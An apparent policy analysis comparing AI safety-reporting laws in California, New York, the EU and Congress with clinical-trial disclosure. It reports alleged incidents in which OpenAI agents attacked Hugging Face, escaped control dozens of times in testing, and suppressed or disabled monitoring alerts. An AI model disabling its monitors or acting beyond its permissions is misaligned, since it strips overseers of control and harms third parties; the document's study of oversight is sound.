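California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The caption of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two older laws, one on unfair competition and one on public nuisance. Neither the caption nor the introduction mentions SB 53.

SB 53 may still play a role in the case. California's unfair-competition law forbids "unlawful" business practices, so the state can base a claim on a breach of another statute. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards, both of which resemble violations of SB 53. But the case is not a suit for SB 53's own $1 million penalties. Neither Boone nor Forlini reports such a suit, though one could be in preparation, since the attorney general's office doesn't comment on investigations.

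Bonta had practical reasons to use the older laws. SB 53 provides only for a fine, and the state had already concluded that the attack didn't have to be reported. In the lawsuit, he can ask a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. SB 53 expressly preserves such remedies under other laws.

According to the complaint, the attack involved hundreds of agents over about two and a half days, and OpenAI learned of it only when Hugging Face got in touch. OpenAI later told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The office subpoenaed details and received public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. These are the state's allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

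OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out the company over a problem every major lab had identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack, had strengthened its safeguards, and would continue to share information with the attorney general.

Much of the dispute is therefore about disclosure, even if the suit doesn't rely on the disclosure law. If a lower reporting threshold had applied, OpenAI would have had to send the state a short report on each qualifying loss of control within 15 days. Instead, Bonta had to use subpoenas to ask about incidents, and he says he still doesn't know how many there were.

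A later episode might have met even the current threshold. Boone reports that OpenAI disclosed in October that its internal agents had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off. If an agent did this by deceiving OpenAI, and in a way that materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, OpenAI had to report it to the state. The public can't check whether OpenAI filed a report, because the law exempts incident reports from public-records requests.

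Bonta acted quickly compared with the FDA, which took fourteen years to issue its first formal finding of a violation in clinical-trial reporting. But he sued over a cyberattack on another company, so the suit gives little indication of what the state would do about a system card that was published three weeks late or left out a risk assessment.

### Advice on carrying out the law

In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, published *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), which gives advice on implementing SB 53 and similar laws. The title summarizes the paper's interpretation of the law, in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, while public bodies check the companies' claims.

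So far the law has relied much more on trusting companies than on verifying what they report. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incidents that companies report, and the attorney general can investigate and sue, but SB 53 requires no independent audit of a company's safety tests. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that California will need to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. They also want the state to prepare for AI systems that fully automate AI research.

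They identify three early choices that will shape the law for years: which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort information about incidents. The disputes over OpenAI show why the level of detail matters. A more detailed framework would give the attorney general a clearer rule to enforce, but a company that wrote one voluntarily would face more legal risk than competitors with vaguer frameworks. Requiring the same level of detail from every large developer would remove that disadvantage.

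It isn't clear which official could impose such a requirement. SB 53 gives no agency a general power to write rules about frameworks, whereas the health department wrote the detailed rule for the American law on trial results. The Department of Technology can recommend new definitions, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

Some contributors to the Carnegie report now work for organisations that the law affects. One of its writers has moved to the Office of Emergency Services and another to Anthropic, while Dean Ball, who was on its advisory group, is at OpenAI. Their experience is useful, but Anthropic and OpenAI have a direct interest in how strictly California interprets the law.

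The federal government could also limit what California does. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws. According to Gallagher, the White House proposed no federal requirements for safety frameworks or independent verification in their place. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, without naming the companies. Those summaries could leave out attacks like the one on Hugging Face unless legislators lower the threshold.

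## Disclosure duties in the European Union and New York

The European Union also requires developers of the most capable AI models to report on the models' risks, but the fullest report goes to a regulator, and the public may see only a summary. New York has largely followed California. Some members of Congress want a national disclosure rule, while the White House wants to override the state laws.

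### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025. Every provider of such a model must keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026). The training summary is the document meant for the public, but Digital Watch's *AI firms fall short of EU transparency rules on training data* reported that several major developers appeared slow to comply, although Hugging Face had published detailed information.

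Providers have heavier duties if their model poses "systemic risk", a category meant for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far. According to the European Commission, the act sets the threshold at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of California's. These providers must test the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

They must also notify the Commission when they know they are developing such a model. This resembles trial registration, because the company gives notice before it knows the results of its final safety tests. The Commission therefore learns of models that California would hear about only after release, if at all. Article 52 of the act requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, while protecting trade secrets. A complete list with release dates would give outside auditors the starting point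 they lack in the United States.

The act leaves much of the detail to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted and companies can choose to sign. The code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing helps a company show that it complies with the act, but isn't conclusive proof. A company that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show compliance in another way.

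According to TechBriefly, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic committed to the code and Meta refused. xAI announced in July 2025 that it would sign only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. The Commission says most relevant providers have signed.

Under the code's transparency chapter, companies give their technical documentation to the regulator on request and to businesses that build on the model, normally within 14 days. The code only recommends releasing it to the public, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

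### The Model Report

The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes the Model Report, the European counterpart of a system card. Signers give the report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules.

The report must contain far more than California's. A company must justify its conclusion that the model's risks are acceptable and provide all the test results relevant to them. For each test, it must include at least five examples of what the model was asked and what it did, chosen at random so that the company can't pick the most reassuring ones. The company must also describe its defences against theft, its plans for developing the model over the next six months, and the access it gave to outside testers. If no independent outsider tested the model, the company must explain why the code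 allowed that.

The company must deliver the report by the time it places the model on the market, and can't redact anything unless a national security law requires it. It can deliver the report up to 15 business days late only if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith and it sends an interim report without delay. The interim report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and how the model changes the wider risk landscape.

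The extended deadline of fifteen business days is three weeks. Google published its first model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro 22 days after the release, before the code existed, so it would have missed that deadline by a day. The extension covers only the paperwork, and the company must still complete a full risk assessment before the model goes on sale. This is sensible because it gives staff time to write up their findings without letting the company delay testing until after release.

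The code is also stricter about upgrades than California's law. A company must update the report if it has reason to think that a change has materially undermined its safety case. The code gives the example of a model whose abilities change materially because it uses more computing power to answer questions, as reasoning modes such as Google's Deep Think do. If the company makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the new assessment and the updated report before releasing the upgrade. It must generally also update the reports for its most capable models every six months.

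Google upgraded Deep Think in February 2026 without a new card. Outsiders can't tell whether it privately sent the AI Office an updated report or decided that the upgrade didn't affect its safety case and sent nothing.

Companies have to publish a summary of the Model Report only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A company that wanted to publish very little could reasonably argue that the public doesn't need a summary to reduce the risk. Companies can also remove sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards. They don't have to publish a summary at all if the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one they have already assessed.

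Signers also report serious incidents to the AI Office, and the deadline depends on the harm:

| Incident involving the model | First report due after the company learns of the model's role |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack or theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

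The second row does not require death or injury. It clearly covers an attack like the one on Hugging Face in July 2026, which California considered below its reporting threshold.

### What the AI Office has done with its powers

For the first year, the Commission couldn't punish companies that breached their duties. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to demand information, test a model itself, require safeguards, restrict sales or order a model off the market. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million, while California's maximum is $1 million per violation whatever the company's size. Refusing to answer a request for information is itself grounds for a fine, according to The Next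 Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

In its guidance on the AI Office's new powers, the European Commission calls "technical compliance dialogues" with companies its first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers, including fines, for cases where dialogue isn't enough. The FDA has described a similar preference for letters over fines in clinical-trial reporting.

The AI Office's first formal requests for information are dated 24 August 2026, three weeks after the powers began, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in Europe, found the office "very cooperative" before August but thought it now expected companies to have their documents ready. The office also opened channels for complaints from the public, whistleblowers and businesses that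 build on the models.

The Commission confirmed on 1 September that it had written to more than 30 companies, which it did not name. AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) described the requests as preliminary to a possible formal investigation. There seem to have been two sets of requests. Nemko Digital, relaying a Euractiv report, says that the 30 or more requests concerned copyright, including the training summaries, while a smaller group of leading developers received questions about safety and security. Those questions covered protection against theft, outside evaluators' access, and what companies did with the evaluators' recommendations. Some developers received no request because the Commission had already been in close contact with them.

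In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the break-ins that both had reported in July. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays reporting by Euronews, the AI Office asked for more after it judged the documents they had volunteered insufficient. By late November the Commission had requested further details, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, adds that the Commission asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

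The act may not cover these incidents. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises the question of whether it applies to a model that escapes from a test environment. If the relevant duties begin when a company puts a model on the market, an unreleased model might fall outside them. The code is clearer, because its signers promise to track and report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which under the code includes development before release. OpenAI and Anthropic may therefore have promised more by signing the code than the act requires.

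Brando Benifei, who helped steer the act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face attack from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). Yet Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* links to an earlier Euractiv story about OpenAI notifying the EU of the hack under the act. Both accounts could be true if the notice was confidential or came after the blog post. Either way, a leading member of parliament apparently couldn't tell whether the reporting system had worked.

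All the enforcement steps made public by early December were questions, and no company is known to have been fined. The lack of fines after four months is weak evidence of failure, given that the FDA had imposed none after almost two decades. But staffing could limit what the AI Office does next. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 people when the powers took effect. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

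In November, Pour Demain also helped write an open letter to EU leaders, which Uuk summarises. The letter argues that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves, and that the EU needs to be able to check claims about computing power and test results. The Model Report's random samples help a little, but the company still runs the tests and draws the samples.

### New York's RAISE Act

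New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the final text closely follows California's SB 53 in many respects.

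The act covers frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York and uses California's computing threshold of 10²⁶ operations. The heaviest duties, as in California, fall on companies with more than $500 million in revenue. They must publish and follow a safety framework, as Davis Polk explains, and file disclosures with the state. Developers must also publish a transparency report with facts such as the model's release date and intended uses. As in California, they must publish it by the time they deploy the model.

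Companies will have less time to report safety incidents in New York than in California, which allows 15 days unless someone is in imminent danger. The Machine Herald's *New York Finalizes the RAISE Act* (2026), an article written by an AI model, gives New York's deadline as 72 hours, the same figure Governor Hochul's office announced when she signed the first version of the act.

Sources differ on the maximum penalty under New York's RAISE Act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* puts it at $1 million per violation. Governor Hochul's office had announced $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and said the attorney general could sue. Even $3 million is small for a company with billions in revenue.

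*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) describes a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services with the power to write rules, which is New York's main advance on California. The office might settle questions that have caused trouble in California, such as how specific a framework must be or when an upgrade needs its own report. It would have to work faster than the US health department, whose detailed rule on clinical-trial results came more than nine years after the law. Many generations of AI models would be released during a delay that long.

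Illinois has adopted a similar framework inspired by SB 53, according to Ziosi and colleagues. Developers could therefore have to give several states much the same information on slightly different terms.

### Congress and the state laws

Bloomberg Government's *AI Transparency Requirements Emerge as Congress Crafts Framework* (2026) reported that AI companies have asked the federal government to replace these overlapping rules with one national standard. One candidate is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026), or H.R. 8094, which two Democrats and a Republican introduced on 26 March. It would give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, a year to write disclosure rules.

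The bill would cover more models than the state laws do. A company would have to comply if its model met any of four tests: more than 10 million monthly users, more than 10 million monthly downloads, more than 10²⁶ training operations, or high performance at tasks that could seriously threaten interests such as security or public health. OpenAI argued that GPT-4.1 wasn't at the frontier, but under the bill that argument wouldn't remove the duty to report on a popular model. Fully open-source models would be exempt.

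Under the bill, companies would have to describe their training data, the model's intended purposes and known risks, the computing power used, and results on standard tests. The tests would cover how the model handles questions on subjects such as biological weapons, hiring and elections. A system card could satisfy the rules if it contained the required information. Companies could redact details for security reasons or to comply with another federal law, but they would have to identify and justify each redaction. Unlike SB 53, the bill doesn't list trade secrets as a permitted reason.

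Its most useful feature for auditors is a central FTC website that would publish the information in a machine-readable format. Software could then compare companies without first finding each card and working out its layout, much as trial trackers do with ClinicalTrials.gov. The site would still be weaker than a trial register because companies would disclose before commercial deployment rather than before testing, so a model that a company tested and abandoned might never appear.

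The House referred H.R. 8094 to its Committee on Energy and Commerce, and PolicySoup's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* lists that as the bill's current stage. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

A second bill, from Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner, would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department, with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*, reported its introduction on 24 September. If a late safety report counted as a violation, a 22-day delay could cost a company $5.5 million, and it would have more reason to publish each day.

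In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate*. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress to override state laws. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress to block one. As of early December, SB 53 remained in force and the RAISE Act was due to start on schedule.

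H.R. 8094 has no clause overriding state law, so by itself it would require a federal report in addition to the state ones. Legislators could combine it with an override, which would give companies the single standard they want. Democrats won both chambers in November, which probably makes Congress less likely to override state laws without imposing a federal disclosure duty, though Trump can still veto whatever they pass.

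### The four designs compared

| Law | What triggers the report | Deadline | Public or confidential | Enforcer | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | A model with systemic risk; threshold of 10²⁵ operations | Market release, or up to 15 business days later on conditions | Full report confidential; public summary only where necessary | AI Office | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
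| California, SB 53 | A new or substantially modified model above 10²⁶ operations | Deployment | Public, with redactions | Attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Much the same as California | Deployment | Public; incident reports go to the state | Department of Financial Services and attorney general | $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations by the governor's account |
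| H.R. 8094 (proposed) | Any one of four tests of use, computing power or risk | Before commercial deployment; the FTC would set the details | Mostly public, on the company's site and the FTC's | FTC | Penalties under existing FTC law; the bill names no figure |

The EU has the largest fines and requires the most information from companies, but it gives outsiders the least opportunity to check whether they have complied. Under the American laws, anyone can read the reports, but no regulator routinely receives the evidence behind them.

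### When only the regulator sees the report

Some details in a safety report are too dangerous to publish. The White House commitments let companies withhold these details from everyone, but under the European code, companies cannot withhold them from the regulator on the grounds that publishing them would be dangerous.

Companies may also be more candid with regulators than with the public. If xAI had sent Grok Code Fast 1's failing honesty score only to a regulator, the company would have avoided the headlines, and the regulator could still have demanded a fix.

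But information held by a regulator doesn't automatically reach the people who need it. The FDA's reviews of antidepressant trials were little help to doctors until researchers compared them with the published results. The AI Office's files could one day be as valuable to researchers, but companies replace their models every few months, so a correction that arrives years later is of little use to people choosing between models.

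Confidentiality also prevents anyone outside the Commission from knowing how many Model Reports arrived on time, how many companies used the 15-day extension or whether the AI Office ever refused one. DeVito's team could audit clinical trials because the register was public. The AI Office could publish the submission dates and its extension decisions without revealing anything about the models.

A small regulator that keeps reports confidential also loses the help of outside groups that would check them for free. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of breaking its own rules on GPT-5.3-Codex only because it could compare the model's system card with OpenAI's framework, both of which were public. Had the documents been confidential, the AI Office's staff would have had to notice the discrepancy themselves.

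The largest American developers will have to publish a report under state law and, if they have signed the code, send a fuller one to the AI Office in Brussels. The office can compare the two to see what the public version leaves out, but the act's confidentiality rules may prevent it from telling anyone what it finds.

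## Why disclosure commitments lapse

American trial sponsors have a legal duty to post results, while AI companies until recently had only voluntary commitments, yet both have published reports late or not at all. The lack of a law therefore can't fully explain the lapses. Other possible causes are confusion over what is due, terms that companies can interpret for themselves, self-assessment, pressure to release quickly, the mild consequences of not reporting, and disorganisation.

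### Unclear duties

People disagreed for almost ten years about which trials the American law covered, and they still count them differently. The FDA estimates that 29.6% of covered trials have no reported results, while an independent tracker puts the share at 21.5%. TranspariMED's *FDA prods more than 2,200 companies and universities* blames a "badly written" law that forces FDA staff to search the files on each trial. A similar dispute arose in AI when Google and its critics disagreed about whether its Deep Think upgrade needed a new report.

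Clearer duties haven't been enough to ensure disclosure. Europe's 2012 guideline covered nearly every drug trial on the register, yet universities left most of theirs unreported. Nobody disputed that Grok 4 was xAI's flagship model, but people used it for weeks without a safety report.

Vague terms let a company decide that no report is due. Google did this by calling Gemini 2.5 Pro "experimental", and OpenAI did it by saying GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model". Trial sponsors have less freedom to do this, but when a sponsor left the end date off a trial's entry in the European register, the tracker did not count that trial as overdue.

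Loose wording doesn't explain every lapse. The American deadline for reporting trial results runs from a date that sponsors themselves enter on the register, and in 2019 most of them had missed it. xAI missed the date it had set itself for a full safety framework. Google and OpenAI could defend their decisions because the wording was loose, but that doesn't explain why they preferred to publish nothing at launch.

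### Companies as their own judges

Companies and researchers may also judge their own conduct too kindly. Most of the late registrants who answered *The BMJ*'s question said they had registered their trials in advance. OpenAI relied on its own judgement that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked the autonomy that would have triggered extra safeguards.

Holden Karnofsky has described this problem from inside a company. He helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in 2025 to work on its version, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy had defined capability levels and the safeguards needed at each, and had committed Anthropic to pause development if it fell short.

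Anthropic's leaders thought its models had a reasonable chance of reaching the next levels within two years. Staff generally understood that the company would then have to protect its model weights from state-backed hackers. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do that in time without pausing, perhaps for years. Anyone who assessed a model therefore knew that finding it had reached one of those levels could do the company great damage.

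Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems to lack relevant capabilities", though he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He had spent a year arguing for a new policy, which gave him a reason to stress the faults of the old one, but his account is more believable because it is awkward for his employer.

Such pressure has more influence when the evidence is weak. Anthropic (2026) says its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing these tests doesn't prove that the risk is high either. In this "zone of ambiguity", an evaluator could reach the convenient conclusion in good faith.

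On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause. It cited ambiguous evidence, a political climate hostile to regulation, and safeguards that no company could achieve alone. Firstpost quotes a further statement in which "heightened competition" is blamed. Gallagher points out that Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht had predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies "once they become inconvenient".

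Karnofsky replies that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy. METR's original proposal also let a company continue if less careful rivals were racing ahead, provided it said openly that it was using this exception. He accepts that Anthropic gave the impression of a firmer promise. One critic replied to his post that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding, and called the change "a meaningful breaking of a promise". If employees did describe the policy that way, the right to revise it is a weak defence.

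Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months, which also covers models it uses only internally. Karnofsky expects these reports to be more honest because a worrying finding no longer triggers a pause. This is plausible, since the old policy penalized Anthropic for the bad finding itself, while the FDA can fine a sponsor for hiding a failed trial but not for having run one. However, Anthropic is now committed to doing much less in response to a bad finding.

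The pressure Karnofsky describes affects what a company concludes more than when it publishes. Anthropic published Claude Opus 4.5's system card on release day while the old policy was still in force. Companies don't always judge themselves leniently. OpenAI rated GPT-5.3-Codex "High" for cybersecurity without definite proof, and xAI published the honesty score that broke its own rule. Outside judgement isn't enough by itself, since anyone can look up an overdue American trial and many sponsors still don't report their results.

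### The chemical industry's voluntary programme

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether a voluntary programme works when members assess themselves and face no real penalty. They studied Responsible Care, which the US chemical industry's main trade association created in 1989. Public opinion of the industry had collapsed, partly because of the accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands.

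Every company in the association had to adopt more than 100 management practices, but each set its own targets for reducing pollution. Companies assessed their own progress every year, and no outsider had to check the results. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member but had never done so for failing to meet the requirements.

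King and Lenox could measure what members did because American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the government since 1987. They collected ten years of data on 3,606 facilities owned by about 1,500 companies and weighted the chemicals by toxicity. They compared each facility's reported emissions with their estimate for a facility of its size and type of production, then combined these scores by company and tracked them from year to year.

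Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the programme. After it began, members improved more slowly than non-members. This gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, so they were cautious about concluding that membership did harm. The test with those controls is weak because it can detect an effect only in companies that joined or left during the period. But neither test gave any sign that the programme helped its members.

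The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the ten years, so a member could have credited the programme with real progress. Only the comparison with non-members showed that the programme did not deserve the credit. AI companies could make the same mistake if they credited their voluntary commitments with every improvement in safety reporting.

The programme closely resembles the AI commitments, in which companies also set their own thresholds and report on themselves. Drawing on Joseph Rees's work, King and Lenox contrast it with the nuclear industry's self-regulation, which Rees considered highly successful. A government regulator backed the nuclear operators' trade body, and once ordered a plant to shut down after the trade body shared its assessment. Europe's large drug companies, which reported nearly all their trials without the threat of fines, also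 depended on a regulator's goodwill.

The study covers one industry, and cutting pollution costs far more than publishing a document. It also can't separate the effect of self-assessment from the effect of having no penalties, because both applied to Responsible Care members.

### The rush to release and the cost of silence

Competition gives AI companies a reason to launch before their documentation is ready. Gallagher reports that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME the company couldn't make commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro three weeks before publishing a model card for it. Academic researchers face a milder form of this pressure, since a new study usually helps their careers more than an old one. More than half of those who missed the NIH's deadline began another NIH-funded trial before reporting the overdue one.

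Competition is a better explanation for abandoning a pause, which could make a company lose its lead, than for a late report on tests the company has already run. OpenAI published reports for o3 and GPT-5 on release day, as Google did for Gemini 3 Pro, although competition was no weaker than when reports were late. Drug companies also compete to bring products to market, but they report trial results on time more often than universities do.

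Failing to disclose has had few consequences. The FDA has not fined any trial sponsor for failing to report results, and three researchers acted on the Medical Research Council's reminders only when their funding was at risk. In AI, xAI drew criticism for a failing score that it could have kept private.

But Europe's large drug companies published without the threat of a fine, and so did the AI developers that issued system cards before California's law took effect. Karnofsky says Anthropic's old policy worked mainly because staff knew their leaders had publicly committed to a goal. He credits the policy with stronger defences against users who try to trick the models into helping with chemical or biological weapons. The risk of embarrassment can evidently work when a company cares about its reputation for safety and can reach the goal, but it is less reliable when few people will notice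 that a report is missing.

### Concealment or disorganisation

Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, blamed missing trial results on concealment, while sponsors' lawyers blamed disorganisation. The 2020 audit by DeVito and colleagues fits the lawyers' account better. Even after adjustment for factors such as experience, companies' odds of reporting on time were about three times those of universities and similar sponsors.

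Researchers' own explanations also suggest disorganisation. Song, Loke and Hooper (2014), in *Why Are Medical and Health-Related Studies Not Being Published?*, reviewed 54 surveys of investigators with unpublished studies. In the typical survey, investigators had never submitted 85% of those studies to a journal. They blamed lack of time or low priority for 33%, an unimportant or negative result for 12%, and problems with a sponsor or funder for 9%, though only four surveys gave a figure for sponsors. The surveys may undercount deliberate withholding, because few people will admit to hiding a result and investigators can cite "low priority" when a result was disappointing.

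If commitments lapse because of disorganisation, hiring someone to file results should help. Stanford's medical school hired two full-time staff, made a master list of its trials and sent department heads a monthly report on the late ones. *Improving ClinicalTrials.gov compliance* (Patton, Basaca and Brown, 2018) reports a 62% improvement, the second largest among the 20 medical schools with the most NIH funding. The monthly reports also put pressure on departments, so the improvement can't be attributed entirely to the new staff.

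Other institutions had almost no staff to do the work. *Evaluating the current landscape of clinical trials registration and results reporting policies* (Keyes, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 162 American academic organisations. The median organisation had half a full-time position for registering trials and reporting results, up from less than a tenth of a position about six years earlier.

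Sponsors can be slow to post trial results even when the drug is approved. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, examined 6,763 studies linked to drugs approved between 2016 and 2024 and found that sponsors took more than a year on average to post results. Some of that delay may have been legal, since a company seeking approval can get an extension. Some of the studies may also have failed, even though the drug was approved.

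Concealment does happen. In *The natural history of conducting and reporting clinical trials*, an interview study, 33 researchers said they had never chosen to leave a trial unpublished. But three of them had worked on company trials that were never published, one of which had a negative result and stopped early over safety. This fits the audit's finding that companies were more likely than universities to leave an overdue trial unreported. Neglect probably explains most missing university results, while companies miss fewer deadlines but may have more results that someone wants to hide.

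One way to tell deliberate lapses from unintentional ones is to check whether bad results take longer to appear. *Systematic Review of the Empirical Evidence of Study Publication Bias* describes a study in which researchers submitted positive trials for publication a median of 1 year after completion and negative ones after 1.6 years. Another study, of 53 trials, found no difference in time to publication. A longer delay for negative results doesn't prove intent, because busy researchers naturally write up exciting results first.

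The same check on AI reports has found little evidence of concealment so far. Google's delayed results for Gemini 2.5 Pro and the Deep Think upgrade showed stronger abilities, but neither model reached a level that Google considers critical. However, Google chose which results to include, and two reports are too few to establish a pattern. OpenAI never published a report for GPT-4.1, so outsiders can't check that model.

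Internal dates would be better evidence of why a report is late. Investigators would need to know when the tests ended, when someone drafted the report and who decided to hold it back. A finished report that executives held back after seeing a bad score would suggest concealment. If nobody had started writing until a journalist called, disorganisation would be more likely. Late reports on the company's weaker models would also point to disorganisation, because a company with something to hide should be late mainly when the results are alarming.

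Google explained the delay for Gemini 2.5 Pro by saying the model was experimental, which fits neither description. If that is true, the delay was a deliberate policy that applied whether the results were good or bad. Such a policy would make it easy to hide a particular result, though it doesn't require anyone to do so.

### Where the comparison with trials fails

The FDA has to monitor thousands of sponsors, including small companies that have closed and researchers who have retired. Only about a dozen AI developers have published safety frameworks, and most are large companies that can easily afford staff to file reports. Disorganisation is therefore a weaker excuse for them, and a regulator could reasonably follow up every missing report. But with so few companies, an auditor can't reliably separate the effect of size or experience on reporting from the habits of one firm.

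Trial sponsors also get a year to report. By then a university's grant may have run out and its staff may have left, which is why reminders and filing staff can help. An AI company is expected to publish on release day, when the people who ran the tests still work there and remember the work but are busy with the launch. If its disclosure process fails, the likely reason is too little time before the deadline.

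ClinicalTrials.gov collects results in a fixed form, whereas AI companies write safety reports as free text, which makes omissions much harder to see. *Reporting of statistically significant results at ClinicalTrials.gov* found that, even with the fixed form, only half of the completed trials it examined with posted results gave an estimate of the treatment's effect or a p-value, a standard measure of statistical significance, for the first main outcome. An auditor who checked only whether results were posted by the deadline could miss how little they would tell a doctor.

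The largest difference from clinical trials is how long the information stays useful. Doctors may prescribe a drug for decades, so a trial result that arrives five years late can still change how they treat patients, and a university can repair much of the damage by reporting its overdue trials. AI companies often replace a model within months. Anthropic supported a laboratory trial to measure biological risk, but says such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. A safety report published six months late has missed most of the period when people were deciding whether to trust the model, though it can still help people who use an older model or want to understand a new one built on it.

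## How well trackers, deadlines and sanctions would work for AI

A safety report matters most in the weeks after a release, so a remedy for late reports has to work fast. The remedies for missing trial results were mostly slow. After an FDA Pre-Notice, the median sponsor took 22 days to submit the required information, as long as Google's entire delay with Gemini 2.5 Pro. But AI regulators would have far fewer cases than the FDA, which has thousands of overdue trials, so they could follow up on every frontier release individually.

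### Trackers

Public trackers of trial results seem to have achieved little alone and much more once British MPs used a tracker's list to question universities. An AI tracker would first need a similar list, and then someone with the authority to act on it.

Illinois will soon have part of a tracker. Its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed in July 2026, copies much of California's SB 53. The act takes effect in January 2027, with some duties delayed until 2028, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* (2026). A version of the bill from before final passage, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state's emergency management agency, and requires the agency to publish the names of those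 that have filed.

That is a list of companies, but a tracker needs a list of models. Each entry should give the date of first public access, any earlier model it builds on, and whether the company accepts that a report is due. If it doesn't, the company should have to say why. OpenAI's claim that GPT-4.1 was "not a frontier model" would then have been on the list on release day, where anyone could challenge it.

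Ideally, a company would open the entry before its final safety tests. The journals' registration rule worked partly because researchers had to register before they knew the result. The same rule for AI would reveal models that a company tested and then abandoned. Companies would object to announcing unreleased products, so the regulator could keep the entry confidential until release or for a fixed period, such as a year.

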